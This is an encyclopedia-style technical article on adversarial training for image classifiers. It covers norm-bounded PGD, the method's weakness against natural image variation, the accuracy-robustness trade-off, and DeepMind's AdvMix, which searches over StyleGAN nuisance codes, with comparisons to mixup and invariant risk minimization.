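# Adversarial training with disentangled image representations for robustness to natural variation

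## Adversarial training and the image changes a norm bound leaves out

Adversarial training with disentangled image representations is a method for helping image classifiers withstand realistic changes to a picture, such as different lighting, make-up on a face or a change of colour. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2019. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from the versions of each training image that it currently handles worst. This method produces those versions with an image generator, a neural network that can redraw a picture with some of its properties altered. Most research on adversarial training instead allows any change that keeps every pixel close to its original value, which excludes most of the changes that daylight, weather and camera position produce.

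### Classifiers, shifts and generators

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "truck" or "smiling". It receives a colour image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The network combines these with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to compute a probability for each label.

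Training needs a measure of error, called a loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

A low average loss on the training images is guaranteed to carry over to new images only when both sets are drawn independently from the same distribution, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues point out in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019), the paper that introduced the DeepMind method. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, as when a classifier trained on sunny streets has to work in snow. Shifts do particular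 damage when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a link between the label and some other property that does not hold in general. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that uses the ocean as its cue for "shark" and so may fail on a shark lying on sand. If nearly all the training sharks are in water, relying on the water lowers the average loss about as much as relying on the fins.

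From here on, natural variation means a realistic change to an image, such as in lighting, colour, pose or weather, that leaves its correct label unchanged. The property that changes is a nuisance factor for the task. Hair colour is a nuisance factor for a smile detector, but not for a program that sorts people by hair colour.

A generator, or decoder, takes a list of numbers, called the latent code, and produces an image, whereas a classifier takes an image as its input. Training the generator on a large collection of images makes random codes produce new images that resemble the collection. A small change to the code then tends to change what the image shows, while a small change to the pixels mostly adds speckle. In a disentangled representation, separate parts of the code control separate factors of the image, so someone could change the colours without changing the pose.

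### Training on the worst norm-bounded perturbation

By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that a carefully chosen, almost invisible change to an image could make a network give a confident wrong answer. Guarding against such changes requires a rule for which ones count, and the common rule limits the change's norm, a measure of its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm stays below a fixed limit, ε. An image's perturbation set is all the images that such changes can produce from it.

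Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, L the loss, and E the average over the data. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes this as two coupled problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even in those worst cases. When ε is zero, training reduces to minimizing the average loss.

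Nobody can check every perturbation, so the inner problem needs a search. The standard search is projected gradient ascent. The literature usually calls it PGD, for projected gradient descent, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and their search runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image inside the perturbation set, so that each pixel value lies within 8 of the original.
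2. Run the network on that image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The gradient tells how the loss would respond if each value rose slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the set: if a value has strayed more than 8 from the original, put it back at the limit.
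5. Go back to step 2, for seven rounds in all, and then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the image that comes out.

One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ), where α is the step size and Π the projection. For example, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive every time, it rises through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth round would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays. The other 3,071 values are updated in the same way at the same time. Each change to the weights comes after seven gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

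The loss has many separate peaks inside the set, so such a search could stop well short of the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had nearly the same height, so one run does about as well as another. The outer step lowers the loss at the perturbed image and ignores how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions with exact maxima. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

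On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single gradient step cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against the strongest search the team tried, with ε at 0.3 of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, which proved harder, the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on unmodified images and 45.8% under a search of 20 steps. Network size also mattered, because small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against a strong search.

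### What falls outside the bound

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 remains 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by 3.1% of its range. Brightening an image by a tenth of the range raises every value by 25.5 levels, more than three times the limit, so the brighter image lies outside the perturbation set. Multiplying each value by 1.1 is gentler, but it still keeps only two groups of values within the limit: those up to 80, and those so close to white that they can't rise by more than 8 levels.

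Shifting an image changes pixel values even more. Where a black region meets a white one, a one-pixel shift changes a value from 0 to 255, which is 32 times the limit, though few people would notice the difference.

The ℓ2 norm has the same problem. Its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniform brightening of 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the limit. Moving a full-height black-white edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each, for a norm of about 9.8. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) that being close in norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary.

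Raising ε to 0.1 would admit the 10% brightening, but it would also admit every other combination of changes up to that size, because the bound limits each pixel value separately. The volume of the allowed set would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The uniform brightenings form one line through this 3,072-dimensional box, and nearly everything around the line is noise. Nothing directs the search toward the line, so a network trained on the results learns mainly to cope with strong adversarial noise.

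To include the one-pixel shift, ε would have to equal the full range of pixel values, and the set would then contain every possible image. Mądry and colleagues note that changing each value by more than half the range is already enough to turn any image plain grey. Even at half the range, the sets for different classes overlap. The average of a cat photograph and a truck photograph lies within half the range of both, so the model would be trained to give the same image two different labels.

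So the problem is the shape of the set of allowed perturbations more than its size. Robey and colleagues conclude this about changes in lighting, weather, background colour and rotation, which they think a small added perturbation cannot represent.

### Does the robustness carry over?

A network that learns to ignore adversarial noise might still become more robust to image changes it wasn't trained on, such as fog or a tilted camera. Several groups have tested this.

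Engstrom and colleagues tested the simplest natural changes, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image width (3 pixels on CIFAR-10). Because only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts varied, they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image and record whether any fooled the network.

| Data and training | Unmodified images | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
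|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, norm-bounded adversarial | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, norm-bounded adversarial | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
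| ImageNet, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Norm-bounded training gave almost no protection against these image changes on CIFAR-10, where worst-case accuracy was 6%, and it made results on the digits much worse. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.55% when a black border kept the whole picture in view, so lost image content does not explain the collapse.

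The rows for "worst of ten" come from a simple form of adversarial training on a natural perturbation set. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unmodified images. Training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by ten. The min-max idea therefore works well for natural changes if the perturbation set contains them.

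They found that gradient ascent, which works reliably on pixels, failed on rotations and shifts. After 200 steps it had lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.69%, while ten random guesses lowered it to 20.13%. The loss has many local maxima along these few meaningful directions, and the search gets stuck on them. A search through a generator's latent code could have the same problem.

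Robustness to weather and lighting has to be measured with a different test. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), used CIFAR-10-C, a test set with 15 computer-generated corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast, each at five strengths. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light, from 68% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 73%. They also cite an earlier test by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe change of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%.

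Part of the harm is the general loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was nine points worse on unmodified images, 87% against 96%. Its average loss on contrast was five points, so those figures do not show a particular weakness to contrast. Fog did affect it more than the ordinary network. It lost nearly 15 points between clear and foggy images, while the ordinary network lost about 6.

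Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad, gradual changes at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. Noise has more of its energy at high frequencies than a natural image does, while fog and contrast changes are mostly at low ones. To test this explanation, the team added wave patterns of equal strength to the images, one frequency at a time. Adversarial training had made the network much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest. On this account, the network has learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

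Yin and colleagues found a limit to this explanation when they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. Accuracy on the fog corruption itself fell, at the highest severity from 74% to 46%. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) later reported that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on the dataset and the architecture as well as the training method, so the trade-off between noise and fog may differ for other datasets and architectures. Training on more varied image transformations helped with almost all the corruptions. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, and it still reached 95% on fog. It averaged 86% over all the corruptions, against 81% for adversarial training.

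The most recent of these tests uses entirely new images instead of computed corruptions. Collins and colleagues generated them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their method, NatADiff, pushes each image toward a mixture of its true class and a wrong one, and also follows the gradient of a known classifier toward the wrong label. The resulting image is meant to contain features of the wrong class while a person would still assign it to the true one. They then tested the images on classifiers that had not been used to generate them.

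Generated images made with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the guide and a similar class as the wrong one fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time and an adversarially trained Inception network 66.8%. Norm-bounded perturbations made with the same guide fooled those two networks on only 4.9% and 8.1% of images. The training therefore offered protection against the kind of change it had covered, but it made little difference against the generated images, on which ordinary networks of the same families had error rates of about 68% to 72%.

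These figures probably overstate the danger. The success rate counts every image that the classifier fails to assign to the intended class, including those in which the generator rendered that class badly. In the same experiments, a simpler diffusion attack that targeted a random wrong class had a success rate of about 30% against nearly every network that had not guided it, regardless of the network's design. This suggests that a fair share of the errors comes from the generator. The two adversarially trained networks also date from 2018, so NatADiff does not show how the strongest robust networks of 2026 would perform.

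### The loss of clean accuracy

Norm-bounded training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training and 87.3% accurate after adversarial training. Papers seldom report both figures, so Bunzel compiled them for 186 robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026). Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, the robust networks lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 8.5 on ImageNet, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 3.5 on CIFAR-10 under the weaker ℓ2 limit. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture. With exact matches alone, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points.

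Researchers disagree about the cause. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the loss can be inherent in the data, and they construct a case in which it provably is. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label. Any one of them is almost useless for predicting the label. Their mean, however, has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, and ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

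If an attacker moves every feature by 0.06, each weak feature that leaned 0.03 toward the right label now leans 0.03 toward the wrong one, and the mean of the weak features gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. A change of that size barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be highly accurate on both unmodified and attacked data from this distribution. Without an attacker, an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features lean toward −1 nearly always comes from an example labelled −1, 5% of which have a misleading strong feature. Under attack, 95% of the examples labelled +1 look exactly like this. The correct label for these inputs is therefore different in the two cases, and the attack makes them 19 times as common. As a result, a classifier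 with 99% accuracy on unmodified data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

Photographs may or may not resemble this construction. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists for many image tasks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

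Another possible explanation is that robust training may need more data, and evidence since 2018 gives this some support. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), Huang, Chen and Lin compare networks trained with different numbers of extra images from a diffusion model. With one million synthetic images, a standard CIFAR-10 network reached 91.4% on unmodified images and 64.0% under attack. With 20 million images and longer training, the same architecture reached 92.4% and 67.3%. Both figures should not have risen together if accuracy and robustness were in strict conflict at this level. A shortage of data does not explain everything, though, since Bunzel finds that even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best ordinary one by almost six points on average. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy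 when there were few training images but reduced it as the number grew.

A third explanation is that some of the lost accuracy depended on shortcuts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high scores on a fixed distribution often rest on shortcuts, so a method that discourages them will lower the score on that distribution while helping on others. This argument concerns robustness to changes of environment, and it fits the example of the shark in the ocean better than it fits pixel noise. The fog results show that norm-bounded training does not consistently help on other distributions.

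Gowal and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the perturbation set, and hold that the two need not conflict once the set consists of realistic changes. Consistent with this, Engstrom and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts left ImageNet accuracy on unmodified images intact. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not rule this out, because it depends on an attacker who can reverse features that really do indicate the label, and natural variation by definition leaves the label unchanged. A network can still lose accuracy if it stops using a nuisance factor that happens to predict the label in both the training and test images.

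### Norm-bounded training in 2026

The core procedure of adversarial training has changed little since 2017. Huang and colleagues still use ten projected gradient steps with ε at 8/255. They add a loss that balances clean and perturbed images, up to 50 million synthetic images, and a term that pulls the classifier's internal features toward those of a diffusion model. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is harder to pass by accident than a single attack.

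Their best CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 95.1% on unmodified images and 72.0% under AutoAttack. The most robust network in Bunzel's survey reaches 93.6% on unmodified images and 75.3% under attack. The comparable figure in 2017 was 45.8%, against a weaker attack. On ImageNet, with ε at 4/255, Huang and colleagues reach 76.3% on unmodified images and 56.4% under attack. This is progress on the problem as Mądry and colleagues posed it, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when no pixel value has changed by more than 3%.

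Norm-bounded training now uses diffusion models to supply extra examples and features, but its inner search still makes small changes to pixels. Scores on these benchmarks measure resistance to such changes. Separate studies test many networks on natural shifts.

### Generators as a source of perturbations before 2019

The idea of using a generator to define the changes predates the DeepMind method. Gowal and colleagues trace it to early work by Baluja and Fischer, who showed that a generative model could create perturbations beyond the transformations people have written as formulas. There is a formula for rotating an image but none for adding make-up or changing the season, and a network trained on images can produce those changes instead.

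Song and colleagues took the idea further in 2018 with an AC-GAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. An AC-GAN's generator also receives the desired class as an input, so they could hold the class fixed and search the latent code for an image that the target classifier gets wrong, with no limit on how much any pixel changes. The experiments covered handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. Without a norm bound, the method relies solely on the generator to produce an image that matches the given class.

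This early work, mostly on attacks, showed that classifiers fail on such images but left open whether training on them would produce a better classifier. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that hardly anyone had demonstrated robustness to large, plausible changes of this kind. The one exception they named had kept each altered image close to its original. To fill this gap, they proposed AdvMix, which runs the min-max search over the part of a latent code that should be irrelevant to the label.

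## The objective: keep the label's part of the code and search over the rest

AdvMix keeps the min-max form of norm-bounded adversarial training and changes the perturbation set. To define the new set, Gowal and colleagues assume an ideal generator, dec, whose latent code has two parts:

x = dec(z∥, z⊥)

The part z∥ holds whatever matters for the label, and the nuisance code z⊥ holds everything else. For a program that reads coloured digits, z∥ would determine the digit's shape and z⊥ its colour. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, had already divided an image's latent features into "core" and "style". They penalised a classifier for changing its prediction between images of the same object or person, which requires grouped photographs but no generator.

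The label must be conditionally independent of the nuisance code:

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥)

In other words, someone who knows z∥ learns nothing more about the label from z⊥. But z⊥ may still be correlated with the label. If every 7 in the training set is green, colour predicts the label very well, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the digit's shape. The condition therefore allows the spurious correlations that the method is supposed to remove.

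An image's perturbation set is every image that results from replacing z⊥ and keeping z∥. For a green 7, this is the same 7 in every allowed colour, however many pixels change. The semantic adversarial risk is the expected loss when the worst member of this set takes the place of each example:

E₍x,y₎ [ max over z̃⊥ in Z⊥ of L(f(dec(z∥, z̃⊥)), y) ]

Here f is the classifier and Z⊥ is the set of allowed nuisance codes. If f misclassifies a particular 7 in one colour out of ten, that 7 counts as a complete failure. The search for the worst nuisance code again uses projected gradient ascent, but it holds z∥ fixed and backpropagates through the classifier and the generator to the nuisance code.

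### Why the best classifier is invariant and correct

Gowal and colleagues state that a model with enough capacity, once it minimises this risk, gives all variants of an image the same output and the correct label. The proof is short if z∥ determines the label:

1. Take the classifier that works out z∥ from the image and returns the label belonging to it. Its loss is zero on every variant, so its semantic adversarial risk is zero.
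2. The loss is never negative, so zero is the minimum, and any other minimiser must reach it too.
3. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, leaving aside cases of probability zero. The worst variant of each example therefore has zero loss, and so do all the others.
4. Every variant thus receives the correct label, which means that all variants of an image receive the same one.

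Real labels are noisier. Suppose people label 75% of the faces with a certain z∥ as "smiling", and a classifier gives this label a probability of 0.9 in bright light and 0.6 in dim light. The search picks dim light for faces labelled "smiling", with a loss of 0.51, and bright light for those labelled "not smiling", with a loss of 2.30, so the average loss is 0.96. A classifier that answers 0.75 in any light has an average loss of 0.56, which is the lowest possible. Any variation in the output lets the search find a higher loss.

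*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) proves this for sets of rotated and shifted images. It also proves that if the label's probabilities are the same throughout each set, the robust minimiser also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. This formally supports the view that realistic perturbation sets need not reduce accuracy.

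The argument uses six assumptions:

- **Generator:** it can produce every image in the data, and every combination of a z∥ with an allowed z⊥ gives a valid image.
- **Irrelevance:** the nuisance code adds nothing about the label once z∥ is known. This fails if, for example, the label is hair colour and z⊥ controls colours.
- **No ambiguous images:** two values of z∥ with different labels never produce the same image. Gowal and colleagues found that several codes of their actual generator can produce one image, which does no harm as long as those codes agree on the label.
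- **Capacity:** the network can represent the ideal classifier. Yang and colleagues require that it can represent every invariant function.
- **Optimisation:** the search finds the worst variant and training finds the best weights. Neither is certain for a neural network.
- **Data:** the average runs over the true distribution. The guarantee covers new colours for the kinds of digit shape that occur in it, but no new shapes.

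Even after training, it is hard to check whether a classifier meets this ideal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that for some problems it may be impossible to determine whether a predictor is invariant, and that the true transformation is usually unknown.

### Recombination and mixup

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the method with 200 points in a plane. Each point has a label y of 0 or 1, and z∥ is 20y. The nuisance code z⊥ is 0 or 10 and does not depend on the label. A point's horizontal coordinate is z⊥ plus noise with a spread of √3, and its vertical coordinate is z∥ plus noise with a spread of 1. The points form four clusters, centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0) for label 0 and on (0, 20) and (10, 20) for label 1.

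They compare two ways of adding points. One is mixup, a popular technique that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced. It blends two training examples, A and B, and their labels:

x̃ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B,  ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform when α is 1. Recombination instead takes one part of the code from each example:

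x̃ = dec(z_A∥, z_B⊥),  ỹ = y_A

If A lies near (0, 20) and B near (10, 0), recombination gives a point near (10, 20) with label 1. Every recombined point falls in one of the four clusters and has that cluster's label. An equal mixup blend of the same two points has a label of one half and lies near (5, 10), where there are no data. With clusters of equal size and a uniform λ, about 35% of mixup's points have a vertical coordinate between 3 and 17, a band that is practically empty in the original data. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours AdvMix, because it has the true latent codes and mixup does not.

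The difference matters more when the data contain a spurious correlation. Suppose the data had only the clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 20), so that horizontal position predicted the label almost perfectly. Recombination would fill in the two missing clusters with correct labels, and horizontal position would no longer predict the label. The mixup points would all lie near the line between the two clusters, where both coordinates still rise with the label.

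Mixup blends the labels of two images because the mixed image contains something of both. A recombined image takes from B only what has no bearing on the label, so it keeps A's label. Blending the labels would train the classifier to treat a 7 in the colour of a 3 as partly a 3. Gowal and colleagues also avoid averaging the nuisance codes, because a point between two allowed codes may not be allowed. In the example, the average of 0 and 10 is 5, a value the nuisance never takes.

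Mixup and recombination also have different aims. Zhang and colleagues wanted the network's output to change linearly between examples, and blending only images with the same label did not produce mixup's gains. Mixup's blended labels can also shift the best solution. In a small example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the label is positive a quarter of the time at x = −1 and three quarters at x = 1. A logistic model trained in the ordinary way reproduces those frequencies exactly, but the best fit under mixup is a slightly flatter curve. Under the assumptions above, recombination does not change the best prediction, P(y | z∥).

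Recombination depends on a code that separates the factors of variation correctly. If the code for the toy data consisted of the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, taking the sum from (0, 0) and the difference from (10, 20) would give (−5, 5), which is outside all four clusters. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same effect with three independent factors mixed by a random matrix. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does not need a clean split. It perturbs the directions in which the training codes vary most, and works best with somewhat weaker perturbations when those directions also contain information about the task. The method is not guaranteed to preserve the relevant content.

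### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant Risk Minimization, or IRM, uses training data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The changing percentage is a sign that grass is an unreliable cue. Gowal and colleagues relate AdvMix to IRM by treating each nuisance code as an environment in which every image has that code. They give IRM's motivation as minimising the risk in the worst environment,

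max over e of E₍x,y₎ in e [ L(f(x), y) ]

and present the semantic adversarial risk as a case of this.

The two expressions differ because one takes the maximum after averaging and the other takes it before. Suppose a classifier misreads each digit in exactly one of ten colours, and each colour is the bad one for a tenth of the digits. Its error is 10% in every single-colour environment, but its semantic adversarial risk, counted in errors, is 100%. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) describes the weaker criterion in terms of an attacker who must choose one transformation before seeing the test examples.

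The expressions are equal only if an environment assigns a separate nuisance code to each example. The toy data would then have 2²⁰⁰ environments instead of two. Gowal and colleagues describe their environments in words as all combinations of codes across the examples, but their formula gives every example in an environment the same code.

IRM does not minimise the worst training risk either. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, want low risk in the worst of all possible environments, including unseen ones, but they train on a different objective:

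min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment e

Here Φ turns the image into features, w predicts the label from them, and Rᵉ is the risk, or average loss, in environment e. "Invariant Risk Minimization" rejects the alternative of minimising the largest training risk. It proves that, under standard conditions, the solution to that problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so the solution can keep the same shortcuts as ordinary training.

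The example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, training on any mix of the two gives a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. The prediction fails badly in a new environment where X₂ takes arbitrary values. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone has bounded risk across all environments.

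AdvMix can train for the worst case without this problem because the generator creates the missing environments. In the regression example, this would mean giving X₂ any value while leaving X₁ and Y unchanged.

Applying IRM to the single-colour environments would be closer to random recombination than to AdvMix. Colour is constant within each environment, and the label depends on shape in the same way in all of them. With enough capacity, a single classifier is optimal in every environment, so IRM's constraint excludes no useful classifier and the objective reduces to the sum of the losses over all the colours.

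Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to discover unknown invariances from data sorted by environment. AdvMix doesn't need the data sorted this way, but someone has to decide beforehand which part of the code is a nuisance.

An experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues on coloured digits shows where the independence condition matters. They divided the digits into two classes and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time on average. They then chose colours that agreed with the final label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network that saw only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

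Colour helps predict the label here even when the shape is known. In the 80% environment, a shape that points to class 1 has that label 92% of the time if the colour agrees and 43% of the time if it does not. Recombining colours would still lead to the invariant classifier, but would lose the extra accuracy that colour gives in training. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) also note in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* that this dataset violates their theory's assumption that the label depends on the image in the same way across environments.

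### When the search should beat random draws

RandMix draws the nuisance code at random and minimises the average loss. This should work just as well if every nuisance code has some chance of being drawn and the network can fit everything, because a classifier with the lowest average loss must then also be right on the rare codes. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, find that the exact distribution of the nuisance does not matter as long as it is independent of the label and gives every value a positive probability.

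Searching should help when difficult codes are rare and the network cannot fit everything. Suppose the generator makes one digit in a thousand green, and a small network can either misread all green digits and no others, or misread the same 1% of digits in every colour. The average error is 0.1% for the first option and 1% for the second, so random recombination favours the first. The semantic adversarial risk is 100% for the first and 1% for the second, so AdvMix favours the second. Which option is better depends on how common green digits are in use, and if they stay at one in a thousand, the first is better.

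Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the role of capacity by comparing ordinary training with training on the worst of several predefined groups. Their networks predicted hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. When the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test. With a strong penalty on the weights, which prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training scored 37.8% and worst-group training scored 86.7%. On bird photographs, worst-group training led by 76.9% to 60.0% even without the stronger penalty. These results are only loosely comparable to AdvMix, because a network could memorise the fixed photographs in these groups, while a generator keeps supplying new variants.

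A worst-case search can also do better than minimizing the average loss, even with unlimited data, if the image does not separate the label from the nuisance cleanly. Puli and colleagues consider two measurements, y − z and y + z, each with added noise, where z is the nuisance. Adding the measurements cancels z. But if the second is less noisy, minimizing the average loss gives it more weight, and the prediction still varies with z. A worst-case search over a wide enough range of z would make the weights more equal.

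In practice, training is far from the ideal limit. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts helped far more than training on random ones, even though the draws were not skewed toward easy cases. Better use of random draws may close part of such a gap. Yang and colleagues found that training on random rotations and shifts, with a penalty when these changed the network's prediction, matched adversarial training with a fraction of the computation. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that random augmentations often conflict and make the network forget earlier ones, and report strong results after correcting for this.

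Searching also makes errors in the generator more harmful. If one nuisance code in a thousand changes the label, random recombination mislabels about 0.1% of the training images, but a thorough search could pick that code for every image. The search selects codes that raise the loss, and a classifier that classifies the altered image correctly has a high loss because the old label is now wrong.

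## Building it with StyleGAN: encoding a photograph and finding its worst variant

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a generator that cleanly separates the label's code from the nuisance code is rarely available, so they used StyleGAN, a GAN that can take a separate latent code at every layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) had introduced StyleGAN a year earlier in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They found that the early layers set the large-scale features of a face and the late layers set its colours. AdvMix keeps the early layers' codes as z∥ and searches over the late layers' codes as z⊥.

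### Two networks and eighteen codes

A conventional GAN feeds its random code into the first layer only. StyleGAN first passes the code through an eight-layer mapping network, which turns a list z of 512 random numbers into another list, w, of the same length. The distribution of z is fixed in advance, and every region of it has to produce images that resemble the training data. Karras and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a training set that contains no long-haired men. The mapping from z to images has to be curved so that this missing combination doesn't appear. The distribution of w is not fixed, so hair length and masculinity can vary along separate, straighter directions.

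A synthesis network then makes the image. It starts from a 4 × 4 grid of values that it learned in training and doubles the resolution repeatedly until it reaches 1,024 × 1,024. There are two layers at each of the nine resolutions, so eighteen in all. Each layer computes a set of feature maps, grids that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The layer then uses w to compute a "style", which consists of a scale yₛ and an offset y_b for each feature map x:

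AdaIN(x, y) = yₛ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + y_b

Here μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation. If they are 4 and 2, a value of 6 becomes 1 after normalisation, and a style with a scale of 3 and an offset of 0.5 turns this into 3.5. The normalisation removes the mean and spread the previous style produced, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Karras and colleagues say this is why changing a few layers' styles changes only certain aspects of the image.

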